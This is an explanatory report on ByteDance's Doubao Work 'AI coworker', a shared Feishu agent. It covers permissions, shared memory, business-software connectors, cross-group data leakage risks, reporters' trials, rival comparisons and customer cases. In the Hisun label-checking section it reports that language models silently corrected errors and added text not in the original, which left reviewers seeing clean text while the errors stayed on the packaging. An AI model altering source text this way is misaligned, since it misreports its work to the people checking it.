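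A shared agent suits jobs that pass from one person to another. It also makes access to information harder to control, because it may answer someone using what it read in a group they don't belong to.

### From Doubao Work Partner to AI coworker

ByteDance introduced the shared agent on 15 September 2026 as Doubao Work Partner (豆包工作伙伴), at the conference where it presented Feishu 8.0. At first only companies in an early trial could use it. More than a thousand took part over the next three months, according to 爱范儿. On 3 December ByteDance renamed it the AI coworker and opened it to all of Feishu's enterprise customers, with a 14-day free trial allowance.

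ByteDance describes the shared agent as the first team agent in China with its own employee identity, 凤凰网科技 reported. The claim is limited to China, and Anthropic had already released Claude Tag, a shared agent for the workplace chat service Slack, in June. Claude Tag also has its own identity, with separate memory and permissions for each Slack channel, according to *豆包工作打出“团队Agent”牌，Workbuddy、千问会跟吗？*, a DoNews column published the day after the September conference.

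The September version already took tasks from different people in a group chat, although a commentary on TMTPost presents the December release as a shift from helping individuals to working with teams. The bigger change in December was that any enterprise customer could have a shared agent. 爱范儿 also considers the agent's ability to work in business software outside Feishu important to the release.

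### Name, department and manager

Setting up an AI coworker resembles registering a new employee. Users search for the AI coworker app in Feishu. If an administrator has allowed them to create an agent, they give it a name and picture, choose its department and reporting manager, and select the colleagues it may work with. Once an administrator approves the request, the agent appears in the company directory.

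A company can set the list of permitted colleagues by person or by department. Anyone outside the list can't find the agent in a search, message it privately or invite it to a meeting, but they may still be able to read what it posts in group chats they share with it.

The agent's department and manager place it in the organisation chart, but it is unclear from the launch reports whether they affect what it can read. An agent in the marketing department may therefore be able to open other departments' files. It is also unclear whether the manager gets any special controls.

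According to TMTPost's description of Feishu's management documents, administrators decide who may create AI coworkers and can set the approval process for adding one to the organisation. Both checks are useful because every new agent is another account that can read company data and run up costs.

A company can also have several AI coworkers. DoNews gives the example of separate ones for content, data and operations. Using separate agents makes it easier to limit each one's access, since an agent that handles design work doesn't need to join the finance team's chats. But someone has to pass information between the agents when a project needs more than one.

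### Taking tasks and chasing people

Team members can tag the AI coworker in a group chat and ask for what they need, as they would a person. The agent can read and reply in groups it has joined and message people and groups it has access to. Team members can also give it tasks in documents and meetings.

The agent doesn't always need a tag to respond. When 爱范儿 told the September version to help whenever a similar request came up, the agent saved this as a standing instruction. This is convenient if the instruction is narrow, such as "add any news link to the topic list", but a vague one, such as "help when people have questions", could cause many unwanted replies.

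The meeting owner has to switch on AI summaries and allow agents to join. Suppose the marketing team is discussing the autumn campaign and nobody knows whether the video is ready. Chen can call the agent by name and ask. While the team moves on to the next item, the agent can check the project table in Feishu Base, read the video team's chat and message the video editor if neither has the answer. It then reports back to the meeting.

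The agent can also follow up afterwards. If the team agrees that Lin will finish the poster by Thursday, it can update the table, create a to-do item and remind Lin as the deadline approaches. In September, ByteDance's product could already detect promises made in a chat and press the person responsible if they didn't reply.

The shared agent can also arrange calendars, handle approvals and send company email, according to 上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026). It can create and edit the same kinds of files as the individual agent.

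A shared agent can receive conflicting instructions. Chen may tell it to move the poster deadline to Friday while the head of sales, in another group, tells it to keep Thursday. An individual agent can ask its only user, but ByteDance's announcements include no rule for whose instruction the AI coworker should follow. The reporting manager would be an obvious person to ask, but a company would have to add that rule to the agent's instructions itself.

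### Memory and skills that belong to the team

The AI coworker keeps a memory that the whole team shares. According to DoNews, it can store information including chat history, documents, meeting conclusions and project progress, and reuse it in other groups and projects. The AI coworker also stores corrections. If Chen tells it that campaign reports must show prices before tax, it can apply that rule when Lin asks for the next report.

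If Lin and Chen had separate agents, Lin would need to copy Chen's instructions or work out the same rule again. Shared memory also helps when people leave. A new marketing manager could take over Chen's campaign without reconstructing every decision from old messages.

The same feature can spread mistakes. If Chen misremembers the tax rule, everyone's reports will be wrong, including those of people who never saw the correction. A rule may also stay in memory long after the reason for it has disappeared. For example, the agent may keep using the delivery times that someone entered for a supplier during a strike, even after the strike has ended.

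A company can fix such errors by viewing and editing the memory in the management console, but someone has to check for them. It would help if the console showed who taught the agent each rule and when, but this feature isn't in the published descriptions.

When a method has worked well, the team can turn it into a skill for everyone to use. A skill is easier to check than a collection of remembered corrections because its instructions are in one place, so it makes sense to use skills for important procedures and memory for smaller preferences and the current state of projects.

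### Two routes into business software

Much of a company's work happens outside Feishu. An online shop may keep its orders and stock in separate systems, while a factory uses a manufacturing execution system (MES) to track production. An AI coworker that can't access these systems can prepare information for them, but a person still has to enter it.

If the software has an API, the company can use a plug-in or connector to let the agent do things such as look up an order, open a work order or update stock. Companies can also build their own plug-ins. 爱范儿, for instance, connected a tool for publishing on its internal network, so that colleagues could use a group chat to request data as a web page.

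If the software has no API, as is common with older programs, the agent can fall back on computer use. The company can set up a network channel for the agent to reach systems that are accessible only internally.

A connector takes more work to set up but gives the company finer control. For example, the company can let the agent look up stock levels but not change them. TMTPost similarly distinguishes reading a file from changing it, and producing a purchase order from approving it. With a connector, the company can make these separate operations and leave out the risky ones.

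With computer use, the agent can try anything its login allows on the screen, and it may click the wrong button if the layout changes. The company can reduce the danger by giving the agent a login with few rights, but an old program may offer only full access or none. In that case, saving the cost of a connector may not be worth the risk.

Both routes also depend on the agent understanding the request. 爱范儿 points out that older automation tools usually need fixed inputs, whereas employees may send a casual message, a screenshot or a spreadsheet. Suppose someone writes, "Send the rest to Chengdu." The agent has to work out which goods and how many before it uses the stock system. A connector can check the order's format, but not whether "the rest" meant 40 boxes or 400.

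### Whose login the agent uses

A company can choose how the AI coworker logs in to business systems. The agent can act with the rights of the employee handling the matter, who will often be the person making the request. It can also use a service account, a shared login that the company sets up for it.

Suppose Lin asks the agent for a customer's contract price, which Lin isn't allowed to see in the sales system. If the agent logs in with Lin's permissions, the system blocks the request. If it uses a service account that can read every contract, the system returns the price, and Lin will see it unless something else stops the agent from passing it on.

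Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. The Caoliao connector carries the same risk. It is therefore safer for the agent to use the employee's rights when handling requests about confidential records.

A company can also create a service account that reads only the fields a job needs. This suits a nightly stock check, which may not run on behalf of any employee and shouldn't stop when the person who set it up leaves the company. It also helps people who need a simple answer, such as whether a parcel has arrived, but have no login to the warehouse system.

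The choice also affects the records. If the agent uses Lin's rights, the sales system may show that Lin opened the contract, even though the agent did. If it uses a service account, the system may show only that account, not Lin. To reconstruct what happened, the company would have to match the sales system's record with the request in Feishu.

If the agent uses an employee's access rights, it is unclear from the published descriptions whose rights would apply in a group task. For example, Chen might ask for a sales summary, and Lin might then ask the agent to add contract prices. The agent could use Chen's rights because Chen started the task, or Lin's because Lin made the latest request.

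### What the agent may carry between groups

Chen and a few senior colleagues discuss the campaign budget in a group that includes the AI coworker but not Lin. The AI coworker also belongs to the design group. If Lin asks the design group how much money is left for posters, the agent may have the answer from a conversation Lin could not read.

Permission inheritance would prevent Lin's individual agent from reading the budget chat, but it doesn't stop the AI coworker, which has legitimate access to both groups. Carrying information between them is one of its main functions. In 爱范儿's September trial, the agent looked up a discussion in one group and brought the conclusion back to another, as the team had asked.

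Companies can limit this by keeping the agent out of a sensitive group or using a separate agent there. They can also mark a group as private, which 爱范儿 describes as a way to stop the AI coworker from passing that group's information to other groups. If Chen marks the budget group private, the agent should still be able to help with the budget there without quoting it to Lin.

The private setting works well for groups that always discuss sensitive matters. It is less useful when someone mentions a colleague's illness or a planned dismissal in an ordinary project chat, because people would have to foresee the problem before writing. It is also unclear whether the setting covers a report that the agent writes in a private group and saves elsewhere, or a lesson it stores in shared memory.

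A stricter system would check whether everyone who will read an answer is allowed to see it, not just the person who asked. Suppose Chen, who is allowed to know the budget, asks about it in the design group. Everyone else in the group would see the reply, so the agent would have to limit itself to information that every member may see, or answer Chen privately.

That rule would make the agent less useful in large groups. In a group of 30, one new contractor could prevent it from discussing most of the project. But a company could apply the rule only to salaries, contracts and similar information, and let the agent share everything else more freely.

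ByteDance's descriptions don't show which check the AI coworker makes. 爱范儿 reported in September that the agent's rights depended on the groups, files and apps it had permission to use, and that Feishu's existing document permissions still applied. This explains what the agent may read, but not whether it checks that everyone who will read its answer is allowed to see the information in it. ByteDance also said in December that companies can isolate sensitive information, but the reports give no technical details. Before putting an AI coworker in several groups, a company could test this by posting a harmless made-up figure in one group and asking the agent for it in another.

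### Confirmation, logs and responsibility

Companies can require the person responsible to confirm important actions, according to 北京商报's report on the December announcement. This is a sensible check before the agent sends a large order or changes a customer's record. The report doesn't specify which actions count as important, whether confirmation is on by default or how the company chooses the person responsible.

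That choice matters for approvals because if Lin can both ask the AI coworker to approve expenses and confirm its actions, Lin could get their own claim through. A company would normally require someone else to approve the claim, and it should keep that rule when an agent handles the process. The announcement lists approvals among the agent's functions but doesn't specify whether the agent can make the decision itself.

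Administrators can trace all of the agent's operations in its logs, according to a DoNews column. For a shared agent, those logs would need to cover more than the final action. If it sent 400 boxes to Chengdu instead of 40, the company would want to know who made the request, which messages the agent relied on, whether it used a remembered rule, whose login it used and who confirmed the transfer. The column doesn't say whether the logs include all these details or how long Feishu keeps them.

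Even a complete log wouldn't settle who was responsible. Lin may have written an unclear request, another colleague may have taught the agent the wrong rule, and Chen may have confirmed the transfer without checking the number. The software could also be at fault. The agent can't compensate the company or answer for the decision, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies.

The launch reports do not state whether ByteDance or the customer would bear losses from an AI coworker's mistakes. Liability would normally depend on the service contract and the law, so a customer should check the contract before letting the agent move goods or money. The customer could reasonably make the manager it reports to responsible for supervising the agent, but only if that manager knows about the duty and can restrict or stop the agent's work.

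### What it costs after the trial

In November, ByteDance began moving the AI coworker to the AI allowance system of Doubao Work and Feishu, according to TMTPost's account of Feishu's help pages. Companies can pay for its work from a shared allowance and set a monthly limit. The reports don't include a price in yuan for use after the 14-day trial.

With a shared allowance, a company doesn't have to buy a separate subscription for every person who gives the agent a task, but it can be harder to see who is driving the cost. A team that asks for a daily report from ten busy groups might use far more than one that asks occasional questions. The monthly limit caps the bill, but the company also needs to know what happens when the agent reaches it. If the agent stops halfway through a stock transfer, somebody has to find out which steps it completed.

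## What reporters found when they tried it

Reporters who tried Doubao Work usually got a usable document, web page or set of slides from a short instruction. The clearest errors appeared when two outlets gave it and rival agents messy business data and checked the figures. The trials show what the agent has done at least once, but not how often it succeeds.

### APPSO's three trials

In August, APPSO, the section of 爱范儿 that covers AI and other software tools, tested the agent for individual use. From a single brief, the agent wrote a plan in Word, a budget in Excel and a set of slides, using 1% of the quota for a five-hour period. The agent also built a portfolio from documents in Feishu and sent a message, which was labeled as sent by Doubao.

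The 1% figure is out of date. By October, individual users had a weekly allowance, and in November ByteDance cut the quota multiplier for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Doubao 2.1 Lite to 0.01, according to 差评's *当大伙都在为token发愁时，豆包工作快把花费干成0元了？* (2026).

In September, when only companies in an early trial could use the shared agent, 爱范儿 got access for APPSO's newsroom. The editors asked the agent to find AI news every morning, judge whether each story was worth covering and learn from their feedback. When someone posted a link from the social network X, the agent read the page, assessed the material and added it to the list of possible stories. The article doesn't say how many of the agent's suggestions the editors used, which would have been a simple test of the agent's judgement.

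The hardest job was changing a plug-in that the editors had built to format articles for WeChat. They also wanted to use it to download articles as Markdown, a plain-text format. The agent unpacked the code, added the function and posted a new version in the group in under ten minutes. Colleagues then found bugs in that version. The agent asked for screenshots and recordings of the errors, reviewed the code and fixed the bugs.

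In December APPSO set up the agent as a permanent project coordinator and added it to the editorial, video and project groups. 爱范儿 reports that the agent found earlier discussions of similar stories, recorded new ones in Feishu Base and checked the video team's schedule for the editors. It also built a dashboard that showed how many stories came in each day and how far along each story was. During meetings it looked up unfinished articles while the editors moved on to the next item.

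APPSO wanted to know how much repeated communication the agent could save and how far the editors could trust it. APPSO says in its headline that the team can't do without the agent, but it doesn't report the hours saved or the number of wrong updates or unwanted messages. If a coordinator passes on the wrong filming date, a whole crew can lose a day, so a few mistakes could outweigh many correct reminders.

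### Other trials of Doubao Work alone

The most carefully checked of these trials came out on launch day. For 光子星球's *实测“豆包工作”* (2026), reporters ran five tests:

- The agent read 116 articles from a cloud drive and made a portfolio page with a summary and labels for each. The reporters checked a sample and found no summary or label that clearly failed to match its article.
- They asked it to change two items on that page and leave everything else alone. It changed only those two.
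- It collected the times and prices of morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai from a travel website and saved them in a spreadsheet. The figures matched the website.
- On an instruction from a phone, it sorted the downloads folder of a locked computer into images, documents and archives. The reporters found no file in the wrong place.
- Three specialised agents researched a month of news about AI office tools and wrote an outline for an article. The reporters checked every news item and link and found nothing invented.

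A person can check the answers to most of these tasks against a source, so the results are more informative than praise for a good-looking page. But the tasks are also fairly easy, since a train timetable has one correct price for each seat, while a sales report may depend on decisions that nobody has written down.

In its two-day trial in August, 智东西 gave the agent a more open task, which was to research the AI office industry. The agent produced a report of about 25,000 Chinese characters with 47 sources, followed by 14 slides with tables and speaker's notes. The reporter thought the slides needed only small changes but doesn't mention checking the sources, which may not all support the report's claims.

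The same reporter had the agent crop dozens of conference photos to just the projected slides. It examined each photo separately, which helped with pictures taken at an angle. It was slow, but every photo in the reporter's sample kept the whole slide. 智东西 concluded that the agent could complete a job from start to finish, but cautioned that it would take time to see how stable it was in complex tasks and how well it suited large-scale use within companies.

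In 衣公子's *科技创业公司聘豆包Agent，我亲自带，实习期表现评价* (2026), a user at a technology start-up described a harder business problem. The company makes a device that aligns parts to within five micrometres, and the writer asked the agent which other industries could use it and which firms to approach. When the writer noticed that an attachment was missing, they interrupted the agent and added the file without restarting the task, and later continued the work from a phone. The article also includes a membership offer, which is a reason to treat its praise with some caution.

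For 凤凰周刊's *把年底杂活丢给豆包工作* (2026), a reporter used the workbenches to add up a year's spending on coffee, plan a holiday in Sanya, rearrange a small flat and update a publishing schedule. From payment records, the agent found 23 coffee purchases worth 1,106.13 yuan. The reporter concluded that the workbenches make it easier to attempt specialist tasks, but that a person still has to check the results. The coffee total, for example, depends on whether the agent recognised every café in the records.

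On 1 December, 差评 tried a new plug-in for Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator, by making a 15-second film about a city that gradually loses its detail. The agent read the storyboard directly from a Feishu document, which the reporter found useful because it saved downloading and uploading files. It also shortened the descriptions into instructions for the video model. Like 鸿辰's rocket animation in November, the film has no correct answer to be compared with, so the trial is better evidence of convenience than of accuracy.

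### Comparisons with rival agents

The first comparison predates Doubao Work. In July, *大厂AI入口大战升级，谁是最能干活的桌面Agent？* (心怡, 2026) compared Doubao's professional edition with Tencent's WorkBuddy, Baidu's 百度搭子 and Alibaba's QoderWork, using the same Mac, the same instructions and the free version of each. One task was to collect the ten latest items from OpenAI's news page in a spreadsheet. Doubao delivered ten items with detailed summaries but showed little of what it was doing.

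Only four items appeared in all four agents' lists. The news page shows items in an order chosen by editors, while OpenAI's news feed lists them by date. Doubao and WorkBuddy used the date order, and the other two used the page's order. Doubao's choice was closer to the instruction, but the instruction should have specified the order to make the test fair.

心怡 also mentions that WorkBuddy failed in the first few attempts, and that the published results come from runs after the reporter had fixed the software environment. That is reasonable for comparing finished work, but it makes WorkBuddy look more dependable than it was. An office worker with the same problem might have given up.

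On 13 September, reporters for 雷峰网's *拆解 WorkBuddy、千问办公和豆包工作，它们其实不是同一种产品* gave Doubao Work, WorkBuddy and Alibaba's QwenWork (千问办公) the same sales records on the same computer, with default settings. The records contained refunds, inconsistent dates, missing departments and suspicious amounts. All three agents produced a spreadsheet, slides and a summary, but their figures for first-quarter sales differed.

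| Agent | Orders counted | Total in yuan | Order with no department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Work | 34 | 2,131,900 | kept and marked for checking |
| WorkBuddy | 32 | 2,109,800 | removed |
| QwenWork | 33 | 1,351,900 | kept as "no department" |

Doubao Work's total was 57.7% higher than QwenWork's, a difference of exactly 780,000 yuan, which matches one suspicious order in the sheet. North China had the highest sales if that order was included; otherwise, East China did. Doubao Work's and WorkBuddy's totals differed by 22,100 yuan, the value of the order with no department.

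None of the totals is necessarily a calculation error. Someone at the company would have to confirm whether the large order was real and decide which orders the report should include. Doubao Work was sensible to flag the order that had no department. But if a manager copies the total straight into a presentation, one unresolved order can change which region appears to be doing best.

The reporters also looked at how each agent worked. QwenWork made a serious error and caught it by testing its own work, and WorkBuddy's main agent corrected nine mistakes after recalculating another agent's results. Doubao Work made no such error in this run, but its log showed no independent recalculation. It copied the 38 rows into its program twice and then mainly checked that the numbers in its files agreed. That check would miss a wrong figure that appeared in every file.

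雷峰网 acknowledges the limits of the comparison. Each agent loaded its own set of instructions, some logs were more complete than others, and the reporters couldn't confirm which model each default setting used. They tested version 2.29.7 of Doubao Work, about two months before ByteDance opened outside models to all users.

In October, DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评* tested four agents on 4,510 monthly records of shops belonging to five drinks brands. Each agent had to write an analysis of 2,000 Chinese characters and make a visual report. The same shop could appear in each month's records from January to September, so an agent that added up all the records could count it nine times. Doubao Work, Moonshot's Kimi and WorkBuddy avoided this mistake, but QwenWork counted three airport shops as 27.

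Doubao Work did miss duplicates within September. The month had 942 records for 940 shops, and only WorkBuddy removed the extra two. Doubao Work also counted one fourth-tier city shop too many for one brand, and put two of another brand's shops in smaller cities than they belonged to. (Chinese businesses commonly rank cities in tiers by size and wealth.)

These errors are minor, since two duplicates raise the September total by only about 0.2%. WorkBuddy got the total right but wrote that about 60% of one brand's shops were in shopping centres, when the correct share was 43.3%. That mistake would probably do more harm to a reader deciding where to open new shops. Doubao Work's web report also had the widest range of charts, with seven interactive groups, but its long scrolling page was awkward to present in a meeting.

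DoNews reported that Doubao Work's team plan cost 198 yuan per seat a month in October, the same as the comparable plans from Tencent and Alibaba. It found that users of all four agents still couldn't predict what a task would cost.

### A benchmark of the underlying model

SaaS-Bench, a set of 106 business tasks that each require several applications, is the only office-task benchmark found with a published score for one of Doubao Work's models. 郑施婧 reported in a September DoNews column that Doubao 2.1 Pro fully completed 1.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came first of 14 models with 3.8%, GPT-5.5 High also scored 1.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 completed none.

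The benchmark has 106 tasks, so these percentages mean that Doubao 2.1 Pro completed two and the best model completed four. That gap is too small to support a ranking. The benchmark also includes marks for intermediate checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on those, so a model could do much of a job and still fail to complete it. The column doesn't give Doubao's checkpoint score.

The result is a reason not to leave the model unsupervised on a long job across several programs. It doesn't measure the performance of Doubao Work itself, whose skills, connectors and access to Feishu could change the outcome. The comparison with other models is also dated. Kimi K2.5 scored zero, for example, but Doubao Work now offers Kimi K3.1 Pro.

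### What a better test would measure

The published trials include too few runs to give much idea of the agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds at 55% of tasks like the five 光子星球 set would still pass all five about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. APPSO chose its own tasks and reported no repeated runs or error counts.

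Early access is another difficulty, because an outlet that has it may work with the product's maker and has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. APPSO's observations could still be accurate, and its September article mentions the bugs. That article, 智东西's trial and the October comparison carry no sponsorship label, but that doesn't prove the reporters had no commercial relationship with ByteDance.

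A better test would start with a fixed set of office tasks and an agreed answer or marking guide for each. The sales sheet would come with a rule for suspicious orders, and some tasks would omit such a rule to see whether the agent asks for one. Testers would run every task many times, record the model and software version, and count abandoned runs as failures. The people marking the work wouldn't know which agent had done it.

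The testers could measure the value of the Feishu connection by running the same tasks with and without access to a company's messages and documents. Without access, a person would collect and upload the files, and the testers would count that time too. For the AI coworker, they would also have to count reminders it sent to the wrong person and information it posted in the wrong group.

The test should time the people as well as the agent. Suppose a report takes a manager three hours by hand. With the agent, the manager spends 10 minutes writing instructions, 40 checking the report and 30 correcting it, which saves 100 minutes. But if the manager finds after checking that one report in four is unusable and writes it by hand, the average saving falls to about an hour. The test should separately count mistakes the manager misses, because they make the agent look faster while leaving someone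 else to deal with the consequences.

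## What customers say they use it for

A company that uses Doubao Work every day can learn things that a reporter can't in a short trial, such as how well it handles a production line breakdown. Several customers have described such use and given figures for the time it saves. They measured most of these savings themselves, and no outsider has published a check of the figures.

### Milk supply at Adopt a Cow

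Adopt a Cow (认养一头牛) is a Chinese dairy company. Its supply chain centre has four AI coworkers, all with the surname Niu (牛, "cow"). 牛犇犇 calculates whether the company will have too much or too little raw milk. 牛吨吨 tracks production and looks for orders the company may be unable to fill. 牛达达 handles dispatch and transfers between warehouses, and 牛满满 handles order fulfilment.

爱范儿 describes an AI coworker that responds when a production line fails. It picks up the details of the fault from a group chat and updates the company's records. It uses the company's rules to work out the likely shortage and which regions it will affect, then sends a proposed response to the person responsible. Once that person confirms, the agent carries out the plan and records the result in the business system. Previously, employees passed the news from one role to the next and recalculated supply and demand at each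 stage.

The company says its daily milk-supply calculation now takes 30 minutes instead of four hours. It is unclear whether the four hours were all work or included waiting for colleagues' numbers. If they were mostly waiting, the company gets its plan sooner but saves less labour. The 30 minutes may also exclude the time someone spends checking the result.

Planning earlier is valuable because raw milk doesn't keep for long. Adopt a Cow says the system can warn of an imbalance 48 hours ahead, but the published account doesn't include how much notice the company had before or how many warnings proved correct. A false warning could lead a manager to buy milk the company doesn't need.

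爱范儿 reported on 3 December that Adopt a Cow's system had been running for four months, so it started in early August, before ByteDance had released Doubao Work or the shared agent. Adopt a Cow must therefore have begun with an earlier product or a test version, and may have made some of the savings before it had an AI coworker.

### Returned goods at Hengan

Hengan, which makes tissues and nappies, uses an AI coworker called 万事通 ("know-it-all") to follow up on returned goods. When a customer's parcel reaches the warehouse but nobody books it in, customer service has to find out whether the courier, the warehouse or a colleague is causing the delay.

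The agent spots these queries in group chats and looks up the order in Hengan's order and warehouse systems. If the goods have arrived but customer service hasn't created a return form, it reminds customer service. If the form exists but the warehouse hasn't booked the goods in, it reminds the warehouse. It escalates cases that have waited more than three days and passes complicated or uncertain ones to staff.

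Hengan told 爱范儿 that it went from a pilot to national use in 11 days. The system covers 13 warehouses and 64 service providers and handles more than 1,000 queries and reminders a day. Response time fell from about three minutes to 30 seconds.

Saving two and a half minutes on each of 1,000 daily queries would save nearly 42 hours of staff time a day, but only if an employee used to work on each query for the full three minutes. A quicker answer also doesn't speed up the return itself. The number of days until the warehouse books in a return and the share of cases that staff still handle would be better measures of success.

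The job suits an agent because most mistakes do little harm. If the agent reminds the wrong warehouse, somebody can reply that the parcel isn't there. Hengan can reasonably let it send routine reminders without a person approving each one.

### Labels for animal medicines

Mistakes have more serious consequences at Hisun Animal Health (海正动保), which makes veterinary medicines and pet supplements. An error in a leaflet could lead someone to give an animal the wrong dose, and the company can't correct a box after printing it. 张雪莹 (2026) describes the company's use of Doubao Work in *“聪明、有耐心”，打工人开始给“高智商同事”立规矩*, a feature for the magazine Vista看天下.

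Hisun's reviewers check every character on leaflets, boxes and carton labels, down to the width of a bracket. Huang Guojian, who is responsible for AI training at the company, wanted software to help, but it first had to read the text correctly. The smallest type is 1.7 millimetres high, and some of it runs vertically or at an angle. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters, made mistakes when it read a whole page at once.

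More dangerously, ordinary language models silently corrected errors, such as a bracket of the wrong width, and sometimes added explanations that weren't in the original. The reviewer would then see clean text on the screen while the error remained on the box.

Huang therefore split the job into steps. A person marks each block of text, OCR reads the blocks separately, and the software puts them back in their original positions. Huang estimates the accuracy of this step at 98 out of 100, and a reviewer looks for missing characters. Doubao Work then uses separate skills to check spelling, regulations and ingredients, and lists each problem it finds and the grounds for it.

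Reviewers compare the list with the original and decide what to change. They also check type size, colour and layout themselves, because the system can't yet check these reliably enough to replace them. For a claim such as "low allergy" on pet food, a person has to interpret the rules and look at the evidence.

Staff time per item has fallen from about 60 minutes to 20, the number of rounds from three to about two, and the time to a final version from about 30 days to less than 20. Each round used to take about 20 minutes, so dropping one would account for half of the 40 minutes saved. The other half comes from faster checking, since the two remaining rounds take about 10 minutes each.

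The agent also caught a dog food design that followed the cat food standard. But 张雪莹 doesn't say how many errors reached print before or after the change, and for a medicine label that number matters more than the minutes saved. One reviewer wanted the agent to check a package with only about twenty characters on it. This is harmless if the reviewer still reads the package, but people who rely on a second check may start reading less carefully.

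When the project began, a colleague asked Huang who would be responsible for a mistake. Hisun says that the company and the employees involved remain responsible for the final text.

### Restocking and medicine searches at Tongrentang

The traditional medicine company Tongrentang (同仁堂) has used Doubao Work to build two tools for its shops. One answers questions such as which of the company's medicines contain sour jujube seed. Each leaflet lists the ingredients of only one medicine, so answering this means searching the whole range, and an ingredient can have several names.

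Liu Cong, who manages operations at a Tongrentang pharmacy in Beijing, used the agent to collect and organise product data. Staff can now search by ingredient, and a search for sour jujube seed returns 22 product entries. Zhang Xueying reports that complex searches used to take more than 10 minutes and now take less than one. The pharmacy had used the tool for two months by early November.

A missing product would give a customer an incomplete answer, and a wrong ingredient could endanger someone who has to avoid it. Liu sets the rules for collecting data and checks samples for accuracy and gaps. A licensed pharmacist still decides whether a medicine suits a customer.

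The other tool suggests how much stock to order. Yang Wenxiu, who works in operations at Tongrentang's Langfang company, built it with Doubao Work after noticing the same ordering problem again in meeting notes. Staff upload three tables covering current stock, three months of stock movements and detailed sales. The tool returns suggested orders, safety stock levels and warnings.

A trial shop sells about 2,000 products, and an experienced employee used to need two to three hours for an order. The calculation now takes about 10 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of manual checking, which saves 1.5 to 2.5 hours per order. Seven shops use the tool every week, so the total saving would be 10.5 to 17.5 hours a week if they are all of similar size.

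The checking is necessary because sales figures can be misleading. When the seasons change, a customer may buy several boxes of a common medicine at once. The tool registers higher sales and may suggest a larger order, but the shop's staff know the purchase was unusual. The same product can also have several codes, so employees asked for the tool to combine them.

Yang estimates that about 70% of the staff doubted the tool at first, and some older employees needed to learn it step by step. The tool should be judged by whether the shops run out of medicines less often without building up stock they can't sell, but the feature article has no figures on either.

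### Car parts and fault reports

The carmaker IM Motors (智己汽车) uses an AI coworker in review meetings with its suppliers. The agent looks up earlier conclusions, records the discussion and follows up on tasks. TMTPost, citing other media, reports that the company says preparing material for one topic now takes five minutes instead of about half an hour. The company also says it has less review work to redo, but gives no number.

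Saving 25 minutes per topic would cut preparation for a 12-topic meeting by five hours. But if the agent retrieved a conclusion that a later meeting had overturned, a supplier could make parts to the wrong specification. The published account doesn't identify anyone who checks the retrieved conclusions before people use them in the meeting.

A research and development team at Bosch uses the agent to gather customers' fault reports from different group chats, summarize them and remind the people responsible. No figures are available for this case. The most serious error would be leaving out a fault, which would be hard for an engineer to notice from the summary. Someone would have to read a sample of the original chats to find out how often that happens.

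TMTPost argues that an agent may detect a production problem but shouldn't change the production plan without a person's confirmation. Adopt a Cow's procedure follows this principle. The published descriptions of how IM Motors and Bosch use the agent cover what it prepares, but not who approves the decisions that follow.

### What "more than 1,000 companies" means

ByteDance said on 3 December that more than 1,000 companies had "connected" (接入) to the AI coworker. According to IT之家, ByteDance's examples were the food company Master Kong, the drinks maker Genki Forest and Bosch China. *豆包工作推出“AI同事”功能，面向所有企业客户开放* (三言科技, 2026) also lists the retailer Miniso, Luckin Coffee and the delivery company J&T Express.

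ByteDance's list of uses includes production orders, transfers of materials, shop restocking and the review of quality documents. The list doesn't match these uses to companies, so it isn't evidence that Master Kong uses the agent to run production or that Genki Forest uses it to restock shops. Public evidence shows little more than that both companies have a connection to the service. 北京商报 reported that Genki Forest's founder, Tang Binsen, attended the final of a student AI contest organised by Feishu and Doubao Work in October. His attendance shows a relationship with ByteDance but doesn't show that Genki Forest uses the agent.

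ByteDance hasn't defined "connected", so the number could include a company where one team created an agent for weekly reports as well as one with a national rollout like Hengan's. It covers only the AI coworker and leaves out companies whose employees only use Doubao Work individually.

These seem to be the companies from the early trial, which 爱范儿 calls a "co-creation trial" (共创试用). The count was published on the morning of the general release, so nearly all the companies in it must have joined during the trial.

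Some may have been paying by then, since Feishu began moving the AI coworker to its paid allowance system in November. The figure is good evidence that many companies were willing to try the product, but ByteDance hasn't published how many pay, how many only took part in the trial or how many still use the agent regularly.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Only three companies, Adopt a Cow, Hengan and IM Motors, have published time savings from the AI coworker. That is at most 0.3% of the companies ByteDance counts. Vendors tend to present satisfied customers, and customers who gave up have little reason to announce it. 爱范儿 published the Adopt a Cow and Hengan cases on the day of the general release, in an article that also mentioned the free trial.

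Feishu's head, Xie Xin, told 北京商报 and other media that Feishu had held more than a thousand contests inside companies for using AI to work more efficiently. These give Feishu an unusually large supply of success stories to choose from. The winning projects don't represent an ordinary employee's results, though the contests can help employees find good uses for an agent.

The companies also compare their work before and after the change, without a similar group that kept working the old way. Tongrentang could make a fairer comparison by recording shortages and unsold stock at its seven shops and at similar shops that still order the old way. If both groups improved over the same months, the tool would explain less of the improvement.

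The companies also say little about costs. None gives the price of its AI use or the hours its staff spent writing rules, connecting systems and training colleagues. Hengan's 11 days show how long the rollout took, but not how many people worked on it. 郑施婧 quotes an example from Zhang Qingyuan, the head of the office software company Kingsoft Office, of how large the running costs could become. If each of 100,000 employees used 1,000 dollars' worth of AI a month, the company would pay 100 million dollars a month and its chief executive would want to know what it got in return.

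A buyer with less orderly records may not get the same results. Hengan's agent, for example, depends on order and warehouse systems that other software can query, so a company that tracks returns on paper would have to digitize those records first. 郑施婧 cites a figure from the research firm Gartner that only 4% of companies have data that AI systems can access centrally and efficiently.

### The agent's share of the savings

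Some of the savings may come from better records rather than the agent. Before Tongrentang's Langfang company had its restocking tool, one round of orders could involve five Excel files and six exchanges in WeChat groups. Putting the figures in one place and agreeing on a formula would have saved time even without AI.

The same could be true of Adopt a Cow. Suppose a shared table in Feishu would have cut the daily calculation from four hours to one, and the agent then cut it to 30 minutes. The agent would account for 30 of the 210 minutes saved, or about 14%. The real share could be much higher, but the company would have to time the work with the shared table alone to find out.

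The agent helped Liu build the database behind Tongrentang's medicine search without outside programmers. An earlier version had depended on a contractor, which made adding functions inconvenient. Once the product data is organised, an ordinary search can find the 22 entries for sour jujube seed.

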